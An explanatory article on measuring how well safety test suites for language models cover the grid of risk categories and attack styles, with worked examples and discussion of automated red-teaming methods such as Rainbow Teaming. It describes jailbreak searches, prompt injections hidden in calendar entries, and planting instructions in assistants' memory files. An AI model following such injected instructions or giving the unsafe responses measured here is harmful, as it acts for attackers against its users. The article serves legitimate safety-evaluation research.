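# Measuring how well a test suite covers the ways a language model's safety behaviour can shift

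## What a coverage figure is

Cell coverage is a measure used in safety testing of language models. Evaluators sort their test prompts into a grid, for example by the kind of harm a prompt asks for and how it asks, and then report the share of cells that contain a test. They treat a high share as evidence that the testing was broad, but the strength of that evidence depends on several assumptions that aren't visible in the percentage.

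### Safety training and safety shifts

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "post-training" for the techniques that developers apply afterwards. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests or answer them harmlessly. Developers show the model examples of such requests with the replies they want, or reward it for those replies, and rely on it to generalise to new requests.

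*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes refusal as a special-case behaviour in which models give much the same reply to very different harmful requests, and the reply depends on little in the prompt beyond a coarse signal of harmfulness. Replies to harmful instructions overlapped with one another significantly more than replies to normal instructions did. If refusal depends on a coarse signal, a prompt that makes the same request in an unfamiliar form may not trigger a refusal.

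A safety shift is a change in the input, such as a new attack style or a new language, under which safety training may stop working. Language is a convenient example because evaluators can see exactly which languages the training included. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports on safety training in 44 languages and tests in 60. The attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts that draw an unsafe response, ended at most 1.2 percentage points higher on the 16 languages absent from training than on the trained ones. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports mixed results for models whose safety training used only high-resource languages, those with plenty of available text. Gemma-2-9B-it had an attack success rate of 1.16% on one multilingual set of harmful requests, while Qwen3-8B had 5.88% on the same set and 23.39% on another. Safety training carried over well in some of these cases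 and poorly in others, and only tests on unfamiliar inputs could have shown which.

A second reason to test beyond the training prompts is that published test prompts can lose their value as tests. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASTRAL*, a paper on a tool that generates safety tests, that developers can use these prompts to train later models.

### The grid and the formula

A test suite is a collection of prompts that evaluators run against a model. To describe its breadth, they sort the prompts along one or more axes, each of which is a property such as risk category or attack style. A cell is a combination of one category from each axis, and the grid is the set of all cells. Ugarte and colleagues sort prompts by 14 risk categories, 6 writing styles (including slang and role-play) and 5 persuasion techniques. Their grid has 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 cells, and their suite has three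 prompts per cell, or 1,260 prompts in total.

The coverage formula is a plain fraction:

cell coverage = number of filled cells ÷ number of cells in the grid

A cell counts as filled when it meets the fill rule, a condition the evaluators set. The simplest fill rule is that the cell holds at least one test.

The table below sorts an invented suite of 80 prompts by three attack styles and four risk categories. Each entry gives the number of unsafe responses out of the number of prompts in that cell, and a dash marks a cell with no prompts.

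| | Fraud | Weapons | Self-harm | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Role-play | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Slang | 4 of 10 | – | – | – |

The grid has 3 × 4 = 12 cells and the suite fills 8 of them, so cell coverage is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%.

Published figures are calculated the same way. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on language models into a grid of four targets by six techniques and maps three widely known test suites onto it. Together the suites cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%, counting two that are only partly covered.

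A coverage figure depends on which cells are counted in the denominator. *DACE* (2026), a method for training models against automated attacks, starts from the 14 risk categories of Llama Guard 4, a classifier that flags unsafe text, and removes two. One is the abuse of code-running tools, which could not be tested because the study's text-only model has no such tools. The other is sexual content, where the classifier wrongly flagged benign prompts far more often than in other categories. With 10 attack styles, the grid shrinks from 140 cells to 120, so a suite that fills all 120 covers 100% of the smaller grid but 86% of the original. Removing the impossible cells is sound, but the sexual-content cells were possible to test and hard to score, so removing them raises the percentage without making the suite any broader.

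### Coverage and attack success rate

Someone or something has to decide whether each response is unsafe. That is the judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model. Once the judge has ruled on every response, the attack success rate follows:

attack success rate = number of unsafe responses ÷ number of test prompts

In the invented suite, the judge found 10 unsafe responses to 80 prompts, an attack success rate of 12.5%. This rate is the share of prompts that drew an unsafe response, while coverage is the share of cells that contain prompts, so either can change without the other. If the developers retrain the model and the same 80 prompts draw no unsafe responses, the attack success rate falls to zero and coverage stays at 67%. If the evaluators instead leave the model alone and write ten prompts for each of the four empty cells, coverage rises to 100% however the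 model responds. The attack success rate drops to 10 in 120, or 8.3%, if the model refuses all 40 new prompts, and rises to 30 in 120, or 25%, if half of them draw an unsafe response. The evaluators could not have predicted which would happen from the original coverage figure.

The attack success rate depends on the mix of tests. Half of the invented suite consists of direct requests, which the model always refuses. Removing them doubles the rate to 25% and reduces coverage to 4 of 12 cells, although the model is the same.

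Ugarte and colleagues' results show that the same coverage can produce very different attack success rates. They ran the same 1,260 prompts against several models then in use. Mistral gave 368 unsafe responses (29%), GPT-3.5 gave 271 (22%) and Llama 3 gave 56 (4%). Those models all date from 2024 or earlier. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), which included newer models such as GPT-5, reports safety as one minus the attack success rate for each risk category. Its results were still uneven across categories, with some models, including Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 mini, doing less well on cybersecurity.

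Changing the judge can also change the attack success rate without changing coverage under the simplest fill rule. Ugarte and colleagues gave candidate judges 353 responses that people had marked as unsafe. GPT-3.5 marked about 33 of them as safe on average, while an early version of Llama Guard marked about 226 as safe. A suite that used that version of Llama Guard would have reported a much lower attack success rate over the same cells.

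### Where the idea comes from

Coverage is an old idea in software testing. A program usually accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers divide the inputs into classes and test each class. Ostrand and Balcer (1988) made this practice systematic in *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*. Their first example is a program that sorts a list. The tester splits the list's length into four classes: empty, one item, 2 to 100 items, and more than 100. Lengths from 2 to 100 share a class because the tester believes that any of them will test the program about as well as any other. A tester who knows that the program reserves memory in blocks of 256 should add a boundary there too.

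The number of possible input combinations is the product of the number of choices for each property of the input. For a command that searches a file for a pattern, Ostrand and Balcer list seven properties with two to four choices each, which gives 1,944 combinations. Testers then add constraints to remove the impossible ones.

The standard definition of coverage percentage is taught to professional testers. The *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), for the entry-level certificate of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), defines it as the number of classes that at least one test exercises, divided by the number of classes that the testers have identified. Cell coverage is the same fraction with cells in place of classes. Coverage is also conventionally independent of the test results. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) notes that testers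 must check a program's outputs, but that the measure of test adequacy does not depend on what the check shows.

A software tester can often read the specification or the code to see why a program should treat two inputs the same way. But nobody has written down the rule that separates the prompts a language model refuses from the prompts it answers, so evaluators have to guess the classes of prompts from outside the model.

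### From a full grid to covered shifts

The claim that a suite covers the shifts means that, for every safety shift that would break the model's safety training, the suite has a test that would reveal it. Software researchers once hoped for a criterion strong enough to support such a claim. According to Zhu and colleagues, Goodenough and Gerhart proposed in the 1970s that all test sets satisfying a criterion should give the same verdict, and that for every error at least one of those sets should expose it. Others soon showed that no computable criterion meets both requirements. The argument from "every cell is filled" to "the suite covers the shifts" rests on five premises, each of which may hold to a greater or lesser degree. The following sections examine them in turn.

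1. A filled cell has had adequate testing. ISTQB's syllabus holds one test per class to be sufficient, on the theory that a defect which one member of the class exposes would show up with any other member. The theory suits a program that returns the same output every time. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, warn that many machine-learning models give varying outputs, so that trying each combination once may be too little. In the invented grid, twelve prompts with one in each cell would score 100%, well above the suite of 80.

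2. The axes capture the differences that change the model's behaviour. Cody and colleagues trained an image classifier on upright handwritten digits and then rotated the test images. Accuracy fell from 99% to 17% at 90 degrees. Their coverage measure, which compares the combinations of features in two sets of images, tracked the fall only when one of the features was sensitive to rotation. Without that feature they found no correlation between coverage and error. A grid of styles and risk categories has the same weakness if every prompt is in English and the model fails in Zulu. Another difference is harder to turn into an axis. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, and every prompt in a test suite falls on the same side of that line.

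3. Testing categories separately stands in for testing them together. Four well-chosen prompts can touch all three styles and all four risk categories of the invented grid while filling only 4 of its 12 cells. ISTQB calls the corresponding criterion Each Choice coverage and notes that it ignores combinations. Evaluators accept such shortcuts because grids grow quickly. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) sorts tests by 124 risk categories, 77 attack methods and 30 environments, which multiply to 286,440 cells. Covering arrays, compact suites that include every pair of categories at least once, are a compromise. A model that handles role-play safely and fraud safely may still fail on fraud in a role-play, and a failure that needs three particular categories at once can slip past a suite built on pairs.

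4. Inputs in one cell behave alike. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program succeeds on all of its members or fails on all of them. When the method goes wrong, they observe, the technical reason is always that a class was mixed: the tested input succeeded and a neighbour failed later. They also prove that with perfect classes, in which the specified and the actual output are both constant, one successful test per class would amount to a proof that the program is correct. Testers therefore cannot expect to have such classes in general. Safety categories are very wide by comparison. Ugarte and colleagues looked at the 839 drug-related entries in one safety dataset and found a single mention of fentanyl, the leading cause of drug deaths; the rest dealt mostly with older drugs such as cocaine and methamphetamine. A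 drugs cell filled from that dataset would count as covered all the same.

5. The cells carry the right weights. The formula gives every cell the same weight, so an empty weapons cell costs the invented suite one twelfth of its score, and so does an empty privacy cell. Hamlet and Taylor separate two purposes of testing that call for different weights. Tests meant to give confidence in daily operation have to follow the pattern of typical use, whereas tests meant to find failures should favour strange inputs and the places where a fault seems likely. They add that catastrophic failures deserve extra effort, because such failures may be too rare to show up in use until it is too late. Equal weights match typical use only if users spread their requests evenly over the cells, and match the expected harm only if every cell is equally dangerous.

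## When a cell counts as filled

Evaluators report "coverage" under different rules for when a cell counts as filled, and the choice of rule changes both the figure and its meaning. Some count a cell as soon as it holds one prompt. Others count it only after an attack there has succeeded, so under this rule a full grid means that the model failed in every cell.

### Four fill rules on one suite

The table below sorts a second invented suite, of 50 prompts, into the same 12-cell grid. As before, each entry gives the number of unsafe responses out of the number of prompts. It now also shows, in brackets, how many of those prompts belong in the cell according to a reviewer who read them all afterwards. The reviewer rejected eight labels, and the evaluators drop those eight prompts when they count by checked labels.

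| | Fraud | Weapons | Self-harm | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0 of 10 (10) | 0 of 8 (8) | 0 of 6 (6) | 0 of 5 (4) |
| Role-play | 2 of 6 (5) | 1 of 3 (3) | 0 of 1 (0) | 1 of 4 (2) |
| Slang | 3 of 5 (4) | 0 of 1 (0) | – | 1 of 1 (0) |

Four fill rules give four coverage figures for this suite:

| Fill rule | Filled cells | Cell coverage |
|---|---|---|
| At least one prompt | 11 of 12 | 92% |
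| At least five prompts | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| At least one successful attack | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| At least one prompt with a checked label | 8 of 12 | 67% |

The highest figure is more than twice the lowest, although the prompts, the model and the responses are the same. Which cells count as filled also depends on the rule. The eight direct requests about weapons fill their cell under every rule except the one that requires a successful attack, because the model refused them all. The only slang prompt about privacy drew an unsafe response and so fills its cell under the success rule, but the reviewer thought it belonged in a different cell. Only two cells, role-play and slang requests about fraud, meet all four conditions. If evaluators combine rules and require five prompts with checked labels, four cells remain and coverage is 33%.

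In their audit of public test suites, Iyer and colleagues set a minimum number of attack methods per cell, rather than prompts. A suite fully covered a cell if it applied at least five methods there or had a dedicated set of tests for it, and partially covered the cell if it applied one to four methods. Leaving out the two partially covered cells reduces their count from 6 to 4 of 24, or 17%. A minimum can have a much larger effect. The suite of Ugarte and colleagues, with three prompts in each of its 420 cells, has 100% coverage under the one-prompt rule and 0% under a five-prompt rule.

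### Tested cells and broken cells

The success rule is common in automated red-teaming, where a program, usually built around a language model, writes attacks, runs them and revises the ones that fail. Developers train the next model on the attacks that work, so they want many different ones, and a cell full of refused prompts gives them nothing to train on.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, write the rule as a formula. A detector gives each response a score between 0 and 1 in each of six threat categories, such as data theft or misuse of tools. A category counts once the highest score that any prompt achieves there passes a threshold:

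coverage = number of categories whose highest score exceeds the threshold ÷ number of categories

Their search must reach a minimum coverage, which is meant to prevent blind spots. They report full coverage for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which means the model failed in all six categories. If it had withstood every attack in one category, coverage could not have exceeded 5 of 6, or 83%, however many prompts the search tried there.

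*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) applies the success rule to agents, which are language models that act through tools such as an e-mail account. The attacks are prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a calendar entry, and the agent follows them. Each cell combines a harmful consequence, an injection method and the place where the injected text sits. A cell counts as filled after one successful test. A test succeeds only if rule-based checks confirm that the consequence occurred and the record of the agent's steps links it to the injected text.

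The rule works well for comparing search strategies against the same agent. He et al. tried a search that only refined promising attacks, and it found 24 triples with an attack success rate of 45.5%. A search that only looked for new ones found 81 triples with a success rate of 40.0%, and combining the two gave 96 triples and 52.4%. The agent did not change, so the differences come from the searches. However, the system works out the possible consequences and methods from each agent's tools, and nobody can say what share of all possible triples the 96 represent.

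The rule becomes misleading when the agent changes. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that three defences reduced the number of triples found in those experiments. MELON, which reruns a task with the user's request masked to spot actions that do not depend on it, removed 18.8% of them. PI-Guard, a trained detector of injections, removed 12.5%, and Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, removed 7.3%. Of the 96 triples, that leaves 78, 84 and 89 respectively. Someone who used the count to measure how broadly the agent had been tested would wrongly conclude that each defence had narrowed the testing.

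The same effect is much larger in Damianakis and Psounis' results. They sort prompt injections into 132 sub-techniques by how they are built, and count each one as covered once an injection that uses it succeeds. For every scenario, their attacker tries the test suite's fixed injection, then writes one injection per sub-technique, then rewrites each failure three times, stopping at the first success. The successful injections covered 78 of the 132 sub-techniques (59%) against Qwen3.6-35B, which anyone can download, and 10 (8%) against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust model they tested.

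Robustness does not account for the whole gap between Qwen and Haiku. The Qwen run had 946 scenarios and the Haiku run had 97. All three annotators had to agree on a label for Haiku, while two were enough for Qwen. Still, the attacker broke 43% of the scenarios on Qwen and only 6 of the 97 on Haiku. The fixed injection broke four of those six, and it accounts for five of the ten sub-techniques. The attacker tried everything on its list against the other 91 scenarios, and the Haiku run came to about 44,500 attempts. The 8% figure reflects how rarely those attempts succeeded but doesn't show how many there were.

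The success-based figure is the product of two others:

broken cells ÷ all cells = (tested cells ÷ all cells) × (broken cells ÷ tested cells)

In the invented suite of 50 prompts, evaluators have tested 11 of 12 cells (92%) and broken 5 of those 11 (45%), and the product of these two rates is the 42% in the table. A suite that tests six cells and breaks all six scores 50%, as does one that tests all twelve and breaks six, although the second gives better evidence about the model. Evaluators therefore need to report tested cells and broken cells separately. He and colleagues come close to this, as their system's map separates confirmed, partial, failed and untested combinations. They do not treat a failed attack as proof of security, and they record where it stalled so that testing can continue from there.

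The count of tested cells should come from the log of what ran, because a plan can overstate it. On the smaller of Damianakis and Psounis's two benchmarks, the model writing the injections refused some of the goals, so 24% of the attempts in the first pass through the list produced no usable text. Scenarios that never broke received an average of 378 attempts instead of the planned 529.

Tested and broken cells are harder to tell apart in the coverage figures of *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026). *AutoRedClaw* generates attacks on personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep instructions and memories in files and reload them in later sessions. Its grid has 9 risk categories and 12 attack strategies, or 108 cells. The paper counts coverage separately for two stages of an attack, planting malicious instructions in the assistant's files and getting it to act on instructions already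 there. Within the first 500 successful samples, the attacks reached more than 65 cells (at least 60% of the grid) at the first stage and more than 95 (at least 88%) at the second.

The curve appears to follow the success rule, because a sample enters the collection only after it has broken a trial agent, OpenClaw running the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After 1,500 generated samples, 46.1% had succeeded at the second stage and 20.1% at the first, the planting stage. Coverage of the planting stage may be lower because the trial agent resisted more kinds of attack or because the search tried fewer kinds. We can't tell which from the curve.

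Li and colleagues then froze 330 of the samples into a benchmark that covers 100 of the 108 cells, or 93%. Because this suite is fixed, the coverage figure again reflects only which cells have tests. It is the same for OpenClaw, on which planting attacks succeeded 65.7% of the time on average across four models, and for the security-oriented assistant SeClaw, on which they succeeded 13.0% of the time. The eight empty cells remain ambiguous, since the trial agent may have withstood every attack there.

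The success rule also makes coverage sensitive to mistakes by the judge. One unsafe verdict fills a cell, so each added test is another chance for a false alarm to fill it. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, 100 safe responses in a cell have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of producing at least one false alarm. A large enough search could then fill most of a grid against a model that never gave an unsafe response. Checks on what happened, like those of He and colleagues, reduce this risk for agents, whose actions leave traces. For a model that only produces text, people have to reread the responses that filled each cell.

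### How little a clean cell shows

Counting tested cells separately raises the question of how much testing a cell needs. Suppose that a cell has had *n* independent tests and the model passed them all. If its true failure rate on prompts of that kind is *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

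| Tests in the cell, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One passed test rules out only failure rates above 95%. Ugarte and colleagues wrote three tests for each cell, but a model could pass all three and still give an unsafe response to more than half of such prompts. Even under the five-prompt rule, the failure rate could be 45%.

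To bring the bound on the failure rate down to 5% in every cell of a 100-cell grid, evaluators need 59 prompts per cell, or 5,900 in total, and the model has to pass every one. The 420 cells of Ugarte and colleagues would need 24,780 prompts, almost twenty times as many as their suite has. The 95% confidence applies to each cell separately, so if the true failure rate were 5% in all 100 cells, about five of them would still pass all 59 prompts by luck. For 95% confidence that the 5% bound holds in all 100 cells at once, evaluators need 149 prompts per cell, or 14,900 in total.

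Pooling cells gives a tighter bound, but only on the average failure rate across them. Each risk category in the suite of Ugarte and colleagues has 90 prompts, spread over 30 cells. If a model passed all 90, treating them as random draws would put the category's average failure rate below about 3%. But one cell in which the model fails half the time adds only 1.7 percentage points to that average, and the model has a one in eight chance of passing all three prompts in that cell.

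Cells with few tests also distort the count of broken cells. If the model fails 5% of the time in a cell, ten tests have a 40% chance of finding at least one failure, and three tests have a 14% chance. Most such cells would be counted as tested and unbroken.

All of these bounds assume that the prompts are drawn at random from all the prompts the cell stands for. Nobody has a list of those prompts, so a person or a language model writes examples, and both return to the same ideas. Li and colleagues observed that a generator without guidance concentrates on a few familiar combinations of risk and strategy and repeats similar scenarios and wording. If 59 prompts come from ten templates, and the prompts from each template all pass or all fail together, the evaluators have only ten independent tests. The upper bound is then 26% instead of 5%. Running one prompt 59 times doesn't help either, since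 it measures only how the model's replies to that prompt vary.

The choice of prompts can also bias the result in either direction. Published prompts that a model has since trained on make a cell look safer than it is, while attackers who search hard for weaknesses find more failures than ordinary requests would. Passing a test against a weak attacker is little evidence that a model would withstand a stronger one. He et al. ran three earlier kinds of attack in the simulated environments of two benchmarks, and none succeeded in more than 0.7% of tests on recent models. Their own system succeeded in 52.4% of tests against the same agent in one of those benchmarks. Part of the gap reflects easier goals, because their system could choose its own harmful goals and user requests while the earlier methods had to work with fixed ones. Even so, a long run of passes against the earlier methods would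 have given a tight bound on the failure rate that was wrong for the attacks the newer system found.

Damianakis and Psounis tested Qwen3.6-35B at two levels of attack effort, using a single taxonomy of 132 sub-techniques. With one injection per sub-technique in each scenario, 54 sub-techniques succeeded at least once. Three rewrites of each failed injection raised that to 78. The 24 added sub-techniques had no success in the first pass, over as many as 946 scenarios. Some were missed because the attacker stops at its first success in a scenario and leaves the later sub-techniques on its list untried there. The model had looked safe against the others because the first wording was poor.

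### Wrong labels

A prompt can fill a cell only if it belongs there, and people often disagree about whether it does. Iyer and colleagues had two experts independently sort 115 attacks into the 24 cells of their fairly coarse grid. The experts chose the same cell for 86.1% of the attacks, and for 89.6% after discussing their differences. Two language models, sorting 200 attacks into the same grid, agreed on 80.5%. These percentages do not measure the error in the paper's coverage figure, because the sorted items were attacks named in research papers, and Iyer and colleagues got the coverage figure by mapping public test suites onto the grid by hand.

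Labelling errors tend to raise measured coverage, because they move prompts out of crowded cells and into empty ones. Suppose 500 prompts all belong in 4 cells of a 24-cell grid, so true coverage is 17%. A labeller misplaces 10% of them, each equally likely to land in any of the other 20 cells. The 4 crowded cells stay filled, and on average more than 18 of the 20 empty cells gain at least one prompt. Coverage under the one-prompt rule rises to about 94%.

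Real errors are less evenly spread. When the two models of Iyer and colleagues assigned a prompt to different cells, their labels usually matched on the attacker's target and differed on the technique. If the 50 misplaced prompts fall in only six neighbouring cells, coverage rises to 10 of 24, or 42%. A five-prompt minimum leaves about two falsely filled cells when errors are evenly spread, but it would still count most of the six neighbours. The experts disagreed most about attacks that extract private information or disrupt a service. Both categories are small, so a single wrong label can change whether a cell counts as empty.

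Checking labels after the run removes many of these errors. Damianakis and Psounis labelled each successful injection afterwards, regardless of which sub-technique their attacker had aimed for. They gave the text to three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5, without saying which attacker wrote it, and required a supporting quote for each label. Only 73% of the successful injections from the pass through the list carried the intended sub-technique. Counting by intended sub-technique, as many automated searches do, would have credited the other 27% to sub-techniques that the annotators did not find.

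The check makes errors. Measured against reference labels that one of the two authors had settled, a single call found 87% of the sub-techniques present, and 89% of those it reported were correct. The model provider's safety filter also blocked some calls, and 4.8% of texts ended up without enough labels to count. Requiring strict agreement can also leave out real attacks. One rival attacker broke four Haiku scenarios with the same text, a bare command. All three annotators recognised it as a plain command but split between two sub-techniques, so the four successful attacks covered none of the 132.

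Annotators could also give one injection several labels, so a single test could fill several cells. On the smaller benchmark, injections from one rival attacker had an average of 5.2 technique labels each, and eight successes covered about 17 of the taxonomy's 34 broader techniques. Damianakis and Psounis's injections averaged 1.6 labels each, and eight successes covered about 9. Prompts that mix techniques fill a grid quickly, but when a prompt with five techniques succeeds, evaluators cannot tell which of them worked. To find out, they would have to remove the techniques one at a time and rerun the attack.

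## Coverage in the archives of automated red-teaming

Some automated red-teaming programs search a grid cell by cell and keep the best prompt they find for each one. Researchers call the resulting collection an archive. After a successful run, every cell holds a prompt, usually one that draws an unsafe response. A full archive can look like a test suite with complete coverage even when it isn't one, because the program also chose which cell each prompt went into, and the best-known design never checks that choice during the search.

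### Quality-diversity search and MAP-Elites

The method comes from evolutionary computation, which improves a collection of solutions by altering them and keeping the better results. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) describes a branch that returns not one best solution but a large set of good ones that differ in features the user has chosen. In one example, a single run finds separate movement settings for each point a six-legged robot might have to reach. Settings that turn the robot right are useless for walking forward, but the search keeps them for right turns and may later adapt them for another direction.

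Each solution has a fitness, which measures how well it works, and a descriptor, which records what kind of solution it is. For attack prompts, fitness usually measures how unsafe the response was, and the descriptor is a pair such as fraud and role-play.

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, is one of the most widely used algorithms of this type. It works as follows:

1. Create an empty grid and place some random solutions in it.
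2. Pick a solution at random from the grid and alter a copy of it.
3. Evaluate the copy, which gives both its fitness and its descriptor.
4. Find the cell that matches the descriptor. If the cell is empty, store the copy there. If it is occupied, keep whichever solution has the higher fitness.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The algorithm determines the descriptor only in step 3, after the solution has run, so the descriptor reflects what the solution actually did. If an alteration meant to produce a left turn makes the robot turn right, the result goes into the cell for right turns.

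*AgenticRed* (2026) evolves whole red-teaming systems and keeps only the best performers, so its archive has no grid of cells to count.

### Archive coverage and QD-score

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues judge a search by two criteria, which are how much of the feature space it covers and how good the solutions are. On a grid, archive coverage is cell coverage under the one-prompt rule. The QD-score also takes in how good the solutions are:

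QD-score = sum of the fitness values of all solutions in the archive

QD stands for quality-diversity. Suppose a search over the 12-cell grid from the earlier examples has reached the state below. Each entry is the fitness of the stored prompt, which here is the probability a judge gives that the response is unsafe. A dash marks an empty cell.

| | Fraud | Weapons | Self-harm | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
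| Direct request | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0.2 |
| Role-play | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | – |
| Slang | 0.8 | – | – | 0.7 |

Eight of the 12 cells hold a prompt, so coverage is 67%. The eight values add up to a QD-score of 3.7, out of a possible 12.

The program now alters the role-play prompt about fraud and gets a role-play prompt about self-harm with a fitness of 0.8. Its cell already holds a prompt with a fitness of 0.3, so the new one replaces it. The QD-score rises to 4.2 and coverage stays the same. In the next round the program produces a slang prompt about weapons, which the model refuses, and the judge scores the response 0.1. The cell is empty, so the program stores the failed prompt there. Coverage rises to 75%, while the QD-score rises only to 4.3.

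The two measures are linked:

QD-score = cells in the grid × archive coverage × average fitness of the filled cells

A QD-score alone therefore cannot distinguish breadth from strength. In a twelve-cell grid, four cells at 0.9 with the rest empty give 3.6, and so do twelve cells at 0.3. The first archive probably contains working attacks in a third of the grid, while the second may contain none. The QD-score also grows with the number of cells, so scores from different grids are not comparable.

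### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to apply quality-diversity search to attacks on language models. Their grid has ten risk categories, including fraud, self-harm and terrorism, and ten attack styles, including slang, role-play and misspellings, for a total of 100 cells. Language models carry out almost every step:

1. The program draws a parent prompt at random from the archive. It also chooses a target cell for the new prompt, with a preference for cells whose current prompts score low.
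2. A model called the mutator rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the risk category of the target cell and once to fit its attack style.
3. A filter compares the new prompt with its parent using BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. It discards the new prompt if the two are too similar.
4. The model under attack answers the new prompt.
5. If the target cell is empty, the new prompt takes it. If not, a judge model reads both responses, picks the more harmful one, and the prompt behind that response keeps the cell.

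Samvelyan and colleagues choose the target cell before generating the prompt, whereas MAP-Elites generates a candidate first and then assigns it to a cell. They give three reasons: a classifier that sorted prompts afterwards could be inaccurate, an unguided mutator might neglect whole categories, and choosing the cell first lets the program focus on the weak parts of the archive.

The judge compares pairs of responses instead of scoring each one. Samvelyan and colleagues expected a search to exploit any fixed scorer, and they tested this by replacing the judge with Llama Guard's estimate of the probability that a response is unsafe. The resulting archive did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, which was not used in the search. Updates also became rare once the scores reached the maximum of 1, whereas with the pairwise judge the archive kept updating with prompts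 that drew less safe responses.

After 2,000 iterations, every archive was full, with 100 prompts, so coverage under the one-prompt rule was 100% for all four target models. Under the success rule, which counts only prompts that GPT-4 judged successful, coverage was about 92% for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

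These archives keep only a small fraction of the prompts a search generates. With 32 prompts per batch, 2,000 iterations produce about 64,000 candidates. The filter removes roughly a quarter of them, and the archive keeps 100 of the rest. A cell's successful prompt may have followed one failed attempt or several hundred, and the finished archive looks the same in both cases.

### How weak evidence fills a grid

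Any prompt that passes the similarity filter can enter an empty cell, even if the model refused it. Samvelyan and colleagues made this explicit in a variant of the method that looks for trivia questions a model gets wrong. A question that failed to produce a wrong answer still entered an empty cell, with a nominal fitness of 0.1, so that later questions could build on it. They reported coverage of 97% for this archive, against 90% for a search that wrote every question from scratch. Both figures include the failed questions.

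In *RainbowPlus*, Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) later ran their own version of Rainbow Teaming with a smaller mutator and half as many iterations. Between 3% and 14% of that version's prompts succeeded against Gemma-2-9B, depending on the seed prompts. They count its output as 100 prompts, one per cell, so if any cell with a prompt counts as filled, the grid was complete even when 97 of the 100 attacks failed.

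A prompt can also be stored under the wrong label. The judge that decides which prompt keeps a cell is given only the two responses. If the mutator is told to write in slang but produces a plain request that works better, the plain request wins the slang cell. Nothing in the search detects the mismatch, and neither of the two success measures checks the attack style afterwards.

Risk category labels are better supported than attack style labels. Samvelyan and colleagues measured success with GPT-4, which looked for any unsafe content, and with Llama Guard, which counted a success only if the response broke the rules of its assigned category. Llama Guard's success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B was 95%, so it classified most responses as belonging to the right category. There is no comparable figure for attack styles, though Damianakis and Psounis's label checks showed how often an attack misses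 its intended label.

A prompt can have more than one correct label. For example, a prompt in which a fictional character, speaking in slang, pleads for help getting an illegal gun for a robbery fits three categories (weapons, criminal planning and violence) and three styles (role-play, slang and emotional manipulation). That one prompt could correctly fill 3 × 3 = 9 cells.

Samvelyan and colleagues built the similarity filter because overlapping categories could fill the archive with near-identical prompts. They ran the search with and without the filter. The table gives the attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, and three measures of repetition. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences each prompt shares with the others in the archive, and ROUGE-L measures a looser kind of overlap. The compression ratio is higher when phrases recur, because a standard compression program can then shrink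 the text further.

| | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

Without the filter, the search reused its most effective prompts across many cells. The archive was more repetitive by every measure but had a higher success rate. Coverage under the success rule would rise from 92% with the filter to 99% without it, so someone who compared only those two percentages would pick the worse test suite.

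The filter also misses some repetition because it compares each new prompt only with its parent. Two prompts from the same parent can go to different cells and still closely resemble each other. A prompt can also differ from its parent but resemble its grandparent. Samvelyan and colleagues report a self-BLEU of 0.42, so a good deal of shared wording survived, though prompts on ten recurring topics will always share some.

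The search depends on this similarity between cells. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a version that wrote each prompt from scratch and another that altered prompts only within their own cells. The full method beat both, because a prompt that works for one kind of crime often needs only small changes to work for another. This helps the search find attacks, but it also means that, when the archive is used as a test suite, 100 filled cells may represent far fewer than 100 separate weaknesses.

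Whether a cell counts as a success also depends on the judge. When Samvelyan and colleagues put a safety instruction at the start of the conversation with Llama 2-chat 7B, 51% of the archived prompts succeeded when judged by GPT-4 and 74% when judged by Llama Guard. Under the success rule, these would be two different coverage figures for the same archives. In a cybersecurity version of the grid, with ten attack tactics and ten prompt lengths, the automatic evaluator marked all 100 cells as successful for each of four models. Human experts put the success rate at 94% for one model, 92% for another and 80% for the other two.

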